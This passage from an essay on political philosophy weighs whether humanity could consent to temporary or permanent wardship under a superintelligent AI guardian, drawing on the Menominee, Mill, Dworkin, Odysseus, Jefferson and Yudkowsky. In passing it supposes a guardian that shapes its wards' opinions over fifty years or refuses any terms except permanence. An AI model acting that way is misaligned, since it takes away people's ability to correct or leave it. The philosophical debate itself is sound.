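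The government had set a date, given almost seven years' notice and chosen people who seemed ready. The Menominee lacked money and control of their own property more than they lacked ability. They had been capable enough to take their guardian to court and win, which counts against reading the result as proof that they still needed guardianship. Restoration put their land back under federal protection, and they went on to adopt a constitution, elect a legislature and open their own clinic.

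People leaving an AI guardian could be in a similar position if it gave back their parliaments but kept the land, or stopped supplying medicine on the day it handed back power. The terms would have to specify what people could take with them, and should let them ask for help again without becoming wards. The Menominee spent twelve years reversing the termination of their federal recognition as a tribe. They could do so only because Congress still existed and could be petitioned, which would not be true of a superintelligence that had shut itself down.

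### Choosing never to leave

Some people might understand all this and still want a wardship with no end. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. We usually respect a man's choices partly because they are evidence of what suits him. Once he is a slave, he can no longer choose to leave, so his staying is not evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concluded, in a passage that Dworkin quotes, "It is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Similarly, if people could not leave a guardian, their staying would not be evidence that they were content.

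Dworkin thinks part of this argument is wrong. The man's later choices may be no evidence of what is good for him, but the law would block his first choice, which was free. He might also be right that slavery was in his interest. A law against such contracts therefore restricts him for his own good, which Mill's rule forbids. Dworkin keeps a narrower principle, that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts.

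Permanent wardship is also milder than slavery, because a guardian has to act for the ward's benefit and may let her decide most things. People already make some irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney, that leave them free to decide nearly everything else. A permanent veto on new pathogens might be more like donating a kidney than becoming a slave, but a permanent guardian with power over everything would be much closer to a master.

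An argument in Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* fits the case better. Mill thought people were usually the best judges of their own interests, but made an exception for someone who "attempts to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him in the distant future. He trusted people's judgement when it came from experience and they could change it if experience proved them wrong. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so on this view people might reasonably agree to a trial but not to a permanent arrangement. After fifty years they would have the experience to judge it, but the guardian could have shaped their opinions by then.

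Dworkin accepts that people can bind themselves for a time. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens, and they untied him once the danger had passed. Humanity might similarly ask a guardian to ignore its pleas during a decade when anyone could make a plague at home, and to release it afterward.

If 90% of people voted for permanent wardship, they would be giving away more than someone who sells himself into slavery, because they would also give away the freedom of the other 10% and of everyone born later. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution should expire after nineteen years. One objection is that every generation binds the next anyway, by running up debts or driving species to extinction. But people can amend or overthrow a constitution they dislike, while the descendants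 of permanent wards could not change or end their wardship.

Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If they could have appointed a permanent guardian of their values, it might still be preventing such marriages. But he also imagines that humanity might permanently impose a bill of rights on its descendants, to rule out the worst things they could do. A permanent ban on slavery is easier to defend than a permanent guardian, because it protects the choices of the people it binds.

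Refusing a guardian would also be a decision on behalf of later generations. If humanity would probably destroy itself without one, many of those people would never be born, and those born under the guardian could hardly wish that their ancestors had refused it. This might justify entering wardship, but it would justify making it permanent only if the danger was permanent too, or if the guardian would accept no other terms. Someone born 150 years into the wardship could agree that her ancestors had needed protection and still object that they gave up her chance to end it.
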